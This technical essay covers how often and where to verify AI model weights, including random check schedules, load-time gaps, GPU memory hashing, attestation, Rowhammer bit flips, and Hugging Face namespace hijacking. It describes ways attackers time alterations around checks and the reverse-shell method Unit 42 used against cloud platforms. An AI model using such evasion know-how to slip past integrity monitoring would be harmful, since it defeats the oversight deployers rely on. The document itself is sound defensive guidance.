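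A deployer's own history may put only a loose limit on the rate of alterations. Suppose it has run ten models for a year each and found no alterations. The deployer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, because at that rthere would still be a 5% chance of ten clean years. At 0.3 a year, the best production interval would be seven and a half hours. To show that the rate is no higher than the 0.02 a year in the example, the deployer would need 150 clean model-years. Clean years count only if the checks would have caught every alteration.

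Underestimating the rate costs more than overestimating it. Suppose the deployer checks every 1.2 days, based on the table's rate. It wastes about $280 a year on unnecessary checks if the true rate is ten times lower, but loses about $2,800 a year more than it would with the right interval if the true rate is ten times higher. When the estimate is this uncertain, it makes sense to check somewhat more often than the formula gives.

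An organisation can also choose an interval without estimating λ. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution for an unknown failure probability, which is the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost. A simpler rule is to divide the largest loss the organisation would accept from a single alteration by the harm per day. If it would accept $25,000 and the harm is $50,000 a day, it must check at least every 12 hours, however rare it thinks tampering is. This rule is easier to defend to an auditor because it depends on one estimate of harm and one decision by management.

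### When the test copy needs stricter checks

The 8.5-day interval depends on the $200 figure, which is too low for a model whose test results will be used to justify its release. If somebody alters the test copy, the developer will have tested a different model from the one it plans to ship.

This can happen without malice. For example, an engineer might fix a loading error by editing the configuration in a shared test directory, halfway through two weeks of safety tests. The two weeks' results then come from different models. An insider could also do it deliberately by putting a better-behaved model in the test directory and leaving the real one in the release directory.

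If tampering during these tests wastes $4,000 a day in repeated work and delay, the formula gives an interval of 1.9 days. If a wrong release decision would do $50,000 of harm a day, as much as tampering in production, the interval falls to 13 hours. This interval is shorter than the one for production because more people can write to test storage.

For a release candidate, though, a schedule matters less than the checks around testing and release. The testers should compare digests immediately before the first test and immediately after the last, and record them in the test report. Whoever approves the release should then compare the digests in the report with those of the files about to ship. At $2 each, these three checks cost $6. They catch the engineer's edit and the insider's swap, but could miss a file that somebody altered and restored between the first two. A long series of tests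 therefore needs more checks, ideally one at the start of each batch.

A model copy's risk tier should depend on which decisions rely on the copy and how many people can change it, not on whether it is labeled "test" or "production". Among test copies, a scratch copy on a researcher's machine may need a check only when it loads, while a release candidate needs at least as much care as the production model.

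### What a check costs

Measured hashing speeds vary widely. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that verifies model files before a program loads them, took 3.3 seconds to hash one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). It ran at an almost constant speed of about 325 megabytes a second across three file sizes. At that speed, the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about seven minutes. *snaproot* (2026), a file verification system, reached about 0.8 gigabytes a second on a processor with special instructions for SHA-256. At that speed, the same model would take about three minutes. But its tests stopped at 500 megabytes, and reading a very large model from disk may take longer than hashing it.

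Checks can be much faster. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) lists 1.8 seconds to verify Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model. That is nearly 8 gigabytes a second, which suggests that the software hashed several parts of the files at once. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that checks on ordinary processors can exceed tens of minutes for models approaching one terabyte. This fits the slower speeds above, which imply 21 minutes for *snaproot* and 51 for *Modelstamp* at that size. Some newer systems, such as *Sentry* (2025), move the hashing to graphics processors.

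Whether these delays matter depends on when the check runs. *Modelstamp* contrasts checking a model once, when a service loads it at startup, with verifying a file again for each request. A seven-minute delay would be tolerable at startup but far too long for every request.

Machine time may be the smaller part of c. Suppose it costs 50 cents per check, and one check in a hundred raises a false alarm that takes up $150 of an engineer's time. False alarms then add an average of $1.50 per check, which brings c to the $2 in the table. Most of them probably come from legitimate updates for which nobody recorded new reference digests. If the deployer records new digests with every release and the false alarms stop, c falls to 50 cents and the best production interval halves to about 14 hours.

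### Fixed and random schedules

The formula treats alterations like equipment failures, which occur independently of the inspection schedule. But an intruder may know the schedule and time alterations to avoid the checks. If the check runs at 3:00 every morning, the intruder can alter the file at 3:30, restore it at 2:30 the next morning, and repeat this indefinitely. The model would pass every check despite being altered for 23 hours a day.

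*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes this attack on small embedded devices. In its example, malicious software could reprogram a city's energy sensors to report false readings, then return them to normal just before a daily check. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) makes the same point about tax inspections. A trader who knew the date of the next inspection would resume paying tax shortly before it.

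The usual answer is to check at random times. In the simplest version, a check is equally likely to start at any moment, no matter when the last one took place. If checks average one a day, a file that stays altered for six hours, a quarter of a day, has a probability of e^(−0.25), or about 78%, of going undetected.

| Schedule | Escape chance, attacker doesn't know the schedule | Escape chance, attacker knows the schedule |
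|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 75% | 100% |
| Random, averaging one a day | 78% | 78% |
| Every 6 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Random, averaging four a day | 37% | 37% |

The table's figures are for a single alteration lasting six hours. Against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, random checks do slightly worse than fixed ones at one check a day and much worse at four a day, because four evenly spaced checks catch every six-hour alteration. The deployer would need about nine random checks a day to catch 90% of them. Random checks work better against repeated alterations. An attacker who alters the file for six hours on each of seven days escapes daily random checks only 17% of the time. An attacker who knows the fixed six-hourly schedule, however, can always escape by altering the file just after a check and restoring it five hours and fifty minutes later.

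If alterations happen at random, checking at random times costs more than checking at regular intervals, because the average wait for the next check is a full average interval instead of half of one. Viscolani gives the best constant rate of random checks as √(λh/c), which for the production model means one every 20 hours on average. The total cost rises by 41%, from about $1,210 to $1,710 a year. A deployer that fears a deliberate attacker should probably accept the extra $500 a year.

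Purely random schedules also leave occasional long gaps. With an average of one check a day, about one gap in twenty lasts more than three days. *ERASMUS* (2017), a design for devices that check themselves, limits these gaps by drawing each interval from a secret random sequence and keeping it between a lower and an upper bound. The device must also hide the timer, because malicious software could otherwise read it and leave before the next check. The lower bound carries a small risk, since an attacker who notices a check knows that the next cannot follow immediately.

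### Attackers who watch the checks

An attacker who can see checks happen gains a further advantage. *Imperfect Inspection Games* describes how researchers moved from timing inspections of a machine that breaks down to timing inspections of an operator who acts strategically. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic inspection game by Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than days and the other side can count the inspections.

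In the simplest case, an inspector makes one inspection a week, and an attacker who sees every inspection plans a single violation. The attacker loses as much if caught as he gains if he succeeds. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/8. As long as no inspection has taken place, the probability rises each day, from 1/7 on the second day to 1/3 on the sixth and 1 on the seventh. The inspector's best strategy is still a poor one, because in three weeks out of four the inspection comes before the last day, and an attacker who has waited for it can then act without risk of being caught. The inspector's expected loss is 0.75 of the attacker's gain. A second weekly inspection reduces it to 0.52.

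A deployer can avoid much of this problem because it doesn't have to limit itself to a weekly quota and can run the check from an account that people with write access to the model cannot observe. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* studies the case where the other side cannot see the inspections and the loss grows with the time until detection. The best policy there is still random, but the inspector can choose the whole schedule at once from a single family of schedules.

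The deployer may gain by announcing that it checks at random times but keeping those times secret. Von Stengel shows that if an inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the other side does best to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. The announcement should deter employees and contractors, who have jobs to lose, more than a foreign intruder who expects no punishment.

The economists Ball and Knoepfle (2023) reach a similar conclusion about hired agents in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* They find that random inspections are best when the agent's main task is to prevent a breakdown and the inspections are accurate. A company that stores somebody else's model is in roughly this position. If inspections are very imprecise, regular ones are better, because a second look soon after the first rarely finds anything new. A digest comparison is extremely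 precise about the files it covers, which favours random timing. In the main version of Ball and Knoepfle's economic model, evidence of misconduct never disappears, but a person who restores an altered file removes the evidence, which makes surprise more valuable.

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) provides experimental evidence from a very different setting. It reports a randomised trial, run with the Chilean government, in fish markets during the September ban on selling hake. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and the researchers sent disguised shoppers to see whether hake was still for sale. Predictable visits were ineffective because vendors hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August. More frequent visits backfired, since vendors learned the routine sooner. Unpredictable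 and less frequent visits led to large reductions in sales.

I would not conclude from this that a deployer should check its models less often. The vendors learned from inspectors they could see, and a background program can be much less conspicuous. But an intruder who watches many checks may learn which directory they read, then keep clean files there while the server loads altered ones from elsewhere. More frequent checks would give the intruder more chances to learn this.

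Random timing also fails if the attacker gets a warning. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malicious software can erase itself when it detects an incoming request for a check, even if it doesn't know the schedule. They add a small piece of hardware that keeps a record of when the device's program memory last changed, which the software cannot alter. The next check covers this record too, so restoring the original program no longer hides the change. The record also makes most checks much faster, because the device doesn't have to read its whole memory again if nothing has changed since the last check.

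A deployer could do something similar with storage that logs every write to the model files and sends the log to a separate system. Any write after the model's approval date is suspicious, even if today's digests match.

The log matters because an attacker may need only a few minutes. Once a server has loaded the altered file, the attacker can restore the original on the disk, and the server will keep answering from the altered copy in memory. No schedule for checking the disk reliably prevents this, so the deployer also has to check the files on every load.

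A deployer can also limit the damage from an intrusion without detecting it. *QFlip* (2019) describes FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of a resource and neither immediately sees when the other has taken it. The defender can retake control without knowing whether it has lost it. For a model, this would mean replacing the files at random times with a verified copy from protected storage and restarting the servers. The deployer should compare the old files with the reference digests before discarding them, or it will destroy any evidence of an intrusion.

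### Checks that miss the same thing every time

The formula also assumes that a check always finds an alteration. Kaio and Osaki consider inspections that each miss a failure with probability b, independently of the others. For a constant failure rate, the best interval is then multiplied by √((1−b)/(1+b)). If half of all checks missed, the production interval would fall from 1.2 days to 17 hours. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for inspections that can err and take time.

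This correction suits a tired human inspector better than it suits a digest comparison, which gives the same result every time. If the manifest leaves out the adapter, every check will miss an altered adapter, so the probability of a miss is 1 however short the interval. Before a deployer moves from daily to hourly checks, it should confirm that the manifest lists every file the server loads and that the check reads the same copy the server does.

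If the deployer saves time by hashing only a randomly chosen tenth of a large model at each check, misses are independent. An alteration in one file has a 90% chance of escaping each check and could go undetected for a long time. If the deployer instead works through the ten parts in turn, it checks every file within ten rounds. With ten evenly spaced partial checks a day, the average exposure is 12 hours if the parts are checked in turn and nearly 23 hours if they are chosen at random. To keep the order unpredictable as well, the deployer can shuffle the ten parts at the start of each day, which gives an average exposure of 14 hours.

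### How often people should audit the checks

A program can compare digests every day, but someone also has to check that the program works. Audit recommendations for AI developers cover this slower kind of inspection, in which people examine an organisation's controls.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, treat annual audits as the baseline. They suggest twice-yearly or quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and after serious incidents, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem appears. They also suggest adding automated continuous auditing, especially for technical controls such as access and logging. They worry that annual findings go out of date, since major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, but also that frequent audits take staff away from safety work.

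In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent evaluators work inside the developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If this is not yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews in the interim, with additional reviews after serious incidents or major changes. They focus on the risks of a developer's own use of AI, but mention the protection of model weights as something such assessments could later cover.

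"Quarterly" in these papers refers to audits, not to file comparisons. An audit costs far more than a digest comparison, so the best interval between audits is longer. If each inspection of the production model cost $20,000 instead of $2, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give a best interval of about 121 days. An organisation can sensibly check its files every day and audit the checking system every few months.

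The auditor can test that system by changing one byte of a model on a spare server that receives no user traffic, then waiting for the alarm. Adding an unlisted adapter would test whether the check detects extra files. Charnock and colleagues note that unannounced reviews give a better picture of normal operations but can be costly to arrange. This test is inexpensive, and the staff who respond to alarms should not know about it in advance.

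The auditor should also measure how long the deployer takes to respond to an alarm. If an alarm takes three days to reach someone who can act on it, every exposure lasts three days longer, however often the checks run. In the production example, that delay would cost an average of $8.22 a day, more than twice the $3.31 a day for the checks and the exposure between them. Moving from daily to hourly checks would shorten the average exposure by less than 12 hours, so the deployer should reduce the alarm delay first.

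## Checking a model while it is running

Comparing digests, however often, checks only the files on disk, but a running model uses a copy in memory. When a server starts, it loads the weights from storage into its main memory and then into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. It usually doesn't read the files again until it restarts.

Suppose a server loaded its model 60 days ago, and the deployer has compared the files on its disk with the manifest every night since. All 60 checks passed. They show what the server would load if it restarted today, but give no information about the weights it is using now. An intruder could have altered a file just long enough for the server to load it, or changed the weights in memory afterward.

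An edit to the file after loading usually has no effect until the next restart. However, some programs, especially those that run models on ordinary processors, map the file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system then fetches parts of the file as the program needs them, so an edit on the disk can reach a running model.

### The gap between checking and loading

The load-time check that OWASP's standard requires can also leave a gap. Commonly, a verification tool reads the files, computes their digests and reports a match, and then a loader reads the same files again. At the slower hashing speed given earlier, checking the 140-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes, so about seven minutes pass between checking the first of its 30 weight files and loading it. Anyone who can write to the storage could replace the file in that time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check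 to time-of-use gap.

Files can change between the check and the load, so the program has to check the same bytes that it loads. It reads each file once into memory that other programs can't change, computes the digest of that copy, and builds the model from it if the digest matches. Later changes on the disk then don't affect the loaded model. If the model is too large for main memory, the program can verify one piece at a time and send each piece straight to the GPU, as long as it answers no requests until every piece has been verified. A simpler option is to copy the files to a disk that only the serving program can write to, then check and load them there.

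*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper from Intel Labs, aims to close the gap between checking a model and using it, but its sample loader hashes the file and then reads it again from the disk. If the caller supplies no keys, the loader also marks the file as verified without comparing its digest with any reference. The paper warns against saving time by storing the result of an earlier check, which goes out of date as soon as someone modifies the model.

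### What Modelstamp checks before opening a file

Opening a model file can be dangerous in itself. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can carry instructions that run while the program rebuilds the model from the stored bytes. If the check comes after that, a malicious file has already had its chance to act. *Modelstamp* therefore finishes its checks first:

1. It reads the manifest and confirms that it is well formed.
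2. If the producer and the deployer share a secret key, it uses the key to authenticate the manifest.
3. It confirms that the model file exists and has the recorded size, then compares the SHA-256 digest.
4. It compares the Python version, the platform and the versions of relevant software packages with those recorded when the producer saved the model.
5. It opens the file.

A failure in any of the first three steps stops the load. A difference in the fourth only produces a warning by default, because a newer package may work just as well. The fourth step is needed because identical weights may behave differently under different software, which digests of the model can't detect. However, *Modelstamp* tracks only nine packages, including scikit-learn and XGBoost. It doesn't track PyTorch, which runs many large language models, or the GPU's drivers. For a language model, it would check the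 file properly but little of the software.

The tool's evaluation also includes eight attempts to substitute or edit files. *Modelstamp* accepted four of them, as expected from its design. In one of the four, the attacker supplied an older model with that model's valid manifest. An attacker could bring back a version this way after the deployer had withdrawn it because of a flaw. The deployer can prevent this by telling the loader which version to expect, as well as which key.

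### From the registry to the running server

An organisation can check a model when it enters the internal registry of approved models, when the deployment system admits a release, when a server loads the files, and periodically while the weights are in memory. The earlier checks take less work because they run once per version or release, but they leave more time for the model to change afterwards.

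In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every model must pass before training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reason. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so a person can decide what to do. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay the gate would add or how many harmless models it would hold up.

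Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines, in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an operator, an add-on that keeps a pod from starting with an unverified model. The deployer first creates a record of where the model and its signature are stored and who is expected to have signed it, then labels each pod that needs the check. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator inserts a small program that must successfully verify the model's signature and files before the main program can start.

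The pod must have the label when Kubernetes creates it. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes next creates that pod. A pod without the label gets no check, so the deployer should have a separate rule that rejects unlabelled pods. Sigstore described the operator as alpha software and planned a stricter version that would reject a bad model before Kubernetes admits the pod.

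A restart can also bypass the check. If the main program crashes, Kubernetes ordinarily restarts it inside the same pod without repeating the preliminary steps, including the check. Suppose the pod passes its check on day 1, an intruder alters the weights in shared storage on day 39, and the program crashes on day 40. The restarted program then loads the altered weights. Read-only storage or a check inside the loader would prevent this.

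### Checking the weights in memory

The manifest is of limited use for checking weights already in memory, because their bytes may no longer match the file's. The loader may have converted the numbers to another format, rearranged them or divided them among several GPUs. The deployer therefore needs a second set of reference digests. To create them, the deployer can have the server load a verified file, hash each block of weights in GPU memory immediately afterwards, and send the results to a separate machine. Later checks hash the same blocks again. They have to leave out the surrounding memory, which changes constantly because it holds users' conversations and intermediate results.

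*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes hashing the model on the GPU itself. The GPU hashes many pieces of the model at once, then combines their digests in pairs and keeps pairing the results until a single digest represents the whole model. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If one piece changes, the program can check the update by recomputing only the digests between that piece and the top of the tree.

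The paper reports that the time to check a 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds, which is plausible given its figures for hardware speeds. The connection between main memory and the GPU carries 32 gigabytes a second, so the weights take at least three seconds to arrive, however fast the GPU can hash them. The paper also reports a hashing time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is possible only for weights already on the GPU. At that speed, checking 140 gigabytes in GPU memory would take about a seventh of a second, so a deployer could do it every few minutes and use very little GPU time.

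The design has several limits. If a model is larger than the GPU's memory, the design loads and hashes it one piece at a time. The server then has to load the weights again to use them, so they could change between the check and their use. The sample code hashes files, not weights in use, although one example command calls for a new verification every 30 seconds. The design also assumes that the GPU is trustworthy. Most importantly, an intruder who controls the server could make the checking program report the expected digests. The paper lists tamper-proof verification as a future capability that depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends hardware protection from the main processor to the GPU.

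A deployer without such tools can instead restart its servers periodically from verified files, as suggested earlier. If it restarts every server weekly, a change in memory lasts at most a week, although the restart does not reveal whether anything had changed.

### What remote attestation leaves unproved

A deployer that rents a server has to rely on reports from a machine it doesn't control. Remote attestation makes those reports harder to fake by having the hardware sign a statement of what the machine has loaded. Intel's TDX, for example, runs software in a virtual machine that it isolates from the host's own administrators. An attestation that covers a model could work as follows:

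1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware records digests of its software.
2. That software hashes the model and adds the model's digest to the record.
3. The deployer sends a random number, so that the machine cannot replay an old answer.
4. The hardware signs the record and the random number with a key tied to the chip.
5. The deployer verifies the signature through the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the digests with the ones it expects.

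The random number proves that the signature is new, but the digests in the record may be old. A server that loaded its model 60 days ago can produce a valid signature today for a measurement taken when the model was loaded. To check the current weights, the deployer needs the protected software to hash them again before it signs the record. The deployer also needs to examine that software, because a digest identifies a program without showing whether it has a flaw that could let someone change the weights.

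Attestation alone doesn't prove which machine answers users' requests. A dishonest host could attest one server and send the requests to another. To prevent this, the protected software can create an encryption key and include it in the signed record. The deployer then accepts only connections that use that key.

These checks rely on the hardware. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes attackers who modify firmware so that it reports false measurements, imitate the trusted hardware, or extract the signing key by observing a chip's power use or timing. An attestation is therefore only as trustworthy as the chip and its manufacturer, and it does not show that the model behaves well.

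### Errors in memory

Weights can also change without anyone writing to them. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges, and a stray particle or a worn component occasionally flips a bit. An attacker can sometimes cause flips deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses its own memory so often that it flips bits in neighbouring memory, which may belong to someone else.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate such an attack on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction switched off. In tests on five image-recognition models, flipping a single bit in the exponent of one weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. Checks of the model files on disk would not have detected the change, because it affected only the copy in the card's memory.

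Error correction stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. This comes close to a continuous integrity check, but it compares the memory with what a program last wrote there, not with what the deployer approved. If a program writes the wrong weights, the hardware computes matching correction bits for them.

In July 2025, NVIDIA told customers that error correction mitigated the problem, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). But *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers offered affected cards with error correction off by default, and that turning it on can reduce speed by up to 10% and memory by 6%.

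The advice is no longer sufficient for some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards, enough to overwhelm error correction. On an A6000 with error correction switched on, they caused about one detected but uncorrectable error an hour. Each one stopped all work on the card until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. They also caused silent errors, in which the hardware passed on wrong data without an alert.

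NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now advises operators to keep error correction on, isolate the GPU from the host's memory, review who shares each GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, so a deployer that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers is much less exposed. For any deployer, a sudden rise in corrected errors is a good reason to reload the model from a verified file, preferably on another card.

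### When a check fails in production

The right response to a failed check depends on which copy failed. Suppose the nightly check finds an altered file on the server that loaded its model 60 days ago. If the server properly checked the file when loading it, it is probably still answering from the correct weights. Restarting the server would either load the altered file or, if the load check works, take the service down.

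Restarting is nevertheless one of the automatic responses in NIST's control SI-7(5), along with shutting the system down and applying controls that the organisation has defined. NIST's discussion, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(5) Automated Response To Integrity Violations*, mentions reversing the changes, halting the system and triggering audit alerts. It also allows different responses for different types of information, so a deployer can set a different one for each place where it checks a model.

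| What failed | What is in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the registry or at admission | A copy that is not yet in service | Quarantine it and leave running servers alone |
| Check at load | The files a new server was about to use | Keep that server down and load a known good copy |
| Scheduled check of the disk | The next load, and possibly the last one | Block restarts from that disk, replace the files and review the last load |
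| Check of memory, or an uncorrectable memory error | The answers users are getting now | Take the server out of service and reload verified files |

Stopping the whole service makes sense when wrong answers would do more harm than no answers. That depends partly on how many alarms are real. Suppose the deployer in the earlier production example checks the weights in memory once a day, and one check in a hundred raises a false alarm. If someone alters the weights 0.02 times a year, the deployer gets between three and four false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 180 is real. Suppose also that altered weights cost $50,000 a day, or about $2,080 an hour, and an outage costs $500 an hour. The expected harm from continuing after an alarm is about $11 an hour, far less than the cost of the outage.

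If the deployer reduces false alarms to one check in 10,000, about one alarm in three is real. The expected harm rises to roughly $740 an hour, and stopping becomes cheaper than continuing. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, stopping may be right even if false alarms are frequent.

Reverting to a known good copy is often better than a long outage or continued doubt about the model. AI News reports that ETSI's standard requires recovery plans for attacks on AI, so that an organisation can restore a "known good state". For a model, this means keeping a complete copy, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, where the accounts that run production cannot change it. The deployer checks this copy against separately stored digests before loading it. A spare server that already has the verified model in memory can take over while the others reload.

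The known good copy should be the current version if possible. An older version may have a flaw that the update fixed, and an attacker who knows that the system reverts automatically could damage a file to bring the flaw back. Before replacing anything, the deployer should save the altered files and the access logs for investigators. Restoring the files does not close the intruder's way in, so the same alteration could reappear.

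Keeping the model running during an alert is reasonable when the evidence suggests the problem is on the disk and the weights in memory passed a check at loading. The deployer can also keep it running when an outage would be dangerous. To limit the possible damage, the deployer can have people review important decisions or withdraw the model's access to other systems. Someone has to be responsible for the alert and set a deadline for stopping or reverting the model, or the exception could last for weeks. Control SI-7(7), which FedRAMP includes in its Class C and Class D baselines, calls for organisations to cover unauthorised changes in their incident response.

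### Updates that nobody recorded

A digest shows that a file has changed, but not whether anyone had permission to change it. Suppose an engineer corrects a mistake in the chat template and doesn't update the manifest. The nightly check will fail just as it would after an attack. If this happens every few weeks, the staff will learn to dismiss the alarm, and they may also dismiss it when an intruder alters a file shortly after a release.

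The quickest way to silence the alarm is to make a new manifest from whatever is on the disk, but every later check will then pass, even for a file that an intruder altered. The operator should instead compare the new digests with those in the release record, which the build system creates before the files reach production. If the record has no matching entry, the alarm stays open.

Deployers can prevent most of these alarms by putting each release in a new directory with its own signed manifest and switching servers to it only when the files and manifest are complete. This also avoids a smaller problem, where a check runs after the new files arrive but before the new manifest does. A server that automatically fetches the latest version from a hub also needs a fixed version number, because otherwise the supplier can change the model without the deployer's approval.

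## What counts as a change of hands, and why it calls for a new check

A deployer can solve unrecorded updates by keeping better records, because it controls both the files and the people who change them. When a model moves to or from another organisation, the deployer has to decide how far to rely on that organisation's records and safeguards.

A model can change hands without any visible sign. One company can buy another without anybody copying a file, and a deployer can start receiving its model from an unfamiliar supplier without changing its own code. A rule to check the model whenever it changes hands will cover neither case unless the organisation defines "changes hands" to include them.

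### Custody and ownership

Custody of a copy means the practical power to read, replace or alter it. A company can find out who has custody by asking who could overwrite the files tonight without anybody's permission. These people usually include its storage administrators, anyone who knows the password of a deployment account, and some staff of the firm that runs the disks. Reading counts as custody because anyone who can read a model can copy it, alter the copy and pass it off as the original.

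Custody often moves with ownership, legal responsibility and control of the publishing account, but each can move alone. Suppose a bank develops a fraud-detection model and uploads it to a cloud host. The host gains only custody, because its administrators can now access the files but the bank still owns the model and answers to its regulator for what the model does.

Whoever controls a publishing account decides which files people receive when they request a model by name. A thief who steals a developer's hub password cannot change the copies that users have already downloaded, but every later download will contain whatever the thief uploads.

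A change of hands is any event that gives a different party custody of a model artefact or authority over it. Authority here means the power to decide who may change the files. A company's new owner has this authority from the first day, even before logging in.

The definition also depends on what counts as a different party, which is better judged by trust domain than by company name. A trust domain is a set of machines and accounts that the same people administer with the same access rules and logs, and one company may contain several. For example, if every researcher can write to the test storage but only four engineers can write to production, a model that moves from test to production changes hands without leaving the company.

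### Seven cases

| Event | Do files move? | Who gains custody or authority? | Change of hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a hub | Yes | The deployer, over its new copy | Yes |
| Upload to a cloud host | Yes | The host | Yes |
| Copy between one company's regions | Yes | Nobody, if the same team runs both | Usually not |
| Restoring a backup | Yes | Nobody, unless another firm kept the backup | Depends on who kept it |
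| Sending a model to a contractor for fine-tuning | Yes, out and back | The contractor, then the client | Yes, twice |
| Acquisition of a company | No | The buyer | Yes |
| Re-registration of an abandoned account name | No | Whoever registers the name | Yes, for later downloads |

A model that a deployer downloads from a hub has already changed hands once, when the developer uploaded it. Between the upload and the download, the hub's staff or anyone with the developer's password could have replaced the files. The deployer therefore has to check the files against the developer's reference digests, not the hub's.

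After an upload to a cloud host, the host has the files but the deployer relies on them, so the deployer has to make sure somebody compares the host's copy with the original. A deployer that uses a model only through a provider's service never has custody of the files and needs other kinds of evidence.

Copying a model from a company's Frankfurt region to its Singapore region is usually routine, because the same engineers run both and the main danger is a damaged copy, which the check at loading will catch. But if a local partner with its own administrators runs the Singapore region, the model has entered another trust domain and the copy counts as a change of hands.

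Restoring a model from a backup isn't a change of hands if the company kept the backup itself, but the company should still check the files against digests it stored elsewhere. If it restores in November a model that it backed up in May, nobody has compared the files for six months, and several people with access may have come and gone.

A contractor who fine-tunes a model needs to confirm that the right model arrived, or weeks of work may go into the wrong one. When the model comes back, the client expects the weights to differ, so the old digests can't be used to verify them and the contractor has to sign new digests. The client can still use the old digests to check files the contractor had no reason to change. The tokenizer should normally match, and if the client ordered only an adapter, so should all the original weights.

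In an acquisition, the files may stay on the same disks with the same digests. But over the following weeks, the buyer's administrators get access, some of the seller's staff leave, and the signing keys and hub accounts pass to new people. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from eight countries' agencies, includes ownership in what to assess in a supply chain, because control can affect a model's performance or bias and may change over time. The buyer should compare the files with the seller's signed manifests on the day the sale closes, so that both companies have a baseline if they later find an alteration.

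Customers of the acquired company don't need to check the copies they already hold, because the sale gives nobody new access to them, but they should find out who will sign the next release.

### Model namespace reuse

Re-registration is probably the easiest of these cases to miss, because the deployer does nothing and its software keeps working. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem in 2025 and called it model namespace reuse.

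On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the author's account name and the model's own name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Developers write this full name into their code, and by default the software downloads the latest version under that name. Two accounts can't have the same name at the same time, but once an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name.

Unit 42 illustrates the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, users' downloads begin to fail, which warns them that something has changed. If a stranger then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry, the downloads work again, and an engineer who saw the error message the day before may assume the problem has been fixed.

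An acquisition can remove even that warning. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry, so users have no reason to update their code. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops working and users receive the stranger's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this takeover may draw less suspicion because there is no outage.

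The researchers tried the method on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face and shows a green tick beside those Google has verified as deployable. Unit 42 found several verified models whose authors had deleted their accounts. It registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, code that connects back to the attacker's computer and accepts commands from it. Once Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers could enter the container running it, although the container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

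They carried out the same attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model, which gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after both attacks.

Unit 42 also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could register. Some of these names were in default settings, which users may never look at. Kaggle also offered several vulnerable models, so a user could receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face. These findings measure opportunities for attack, and the only takeovers Unit 42 describes are those it carried out itself.

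Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither its report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a fix from either company. Google's scan may still miss a stranger who registers a name within hours of its deletion, because the account will exist again by the next scan.

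Unit 42 recommends that developers pin the version, which means requesting a model by exact version as well as by name. Hugging Face identifies each saved version by a value computed from its contents, so a stranger's upload has a different identifier and the request fails. Pinning still relies on the hub to deliver the version requested. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 recommends that deployers keep a scanned and verified copy in their own storage. It also advises developers to search their code for model names, including in comments and default values.

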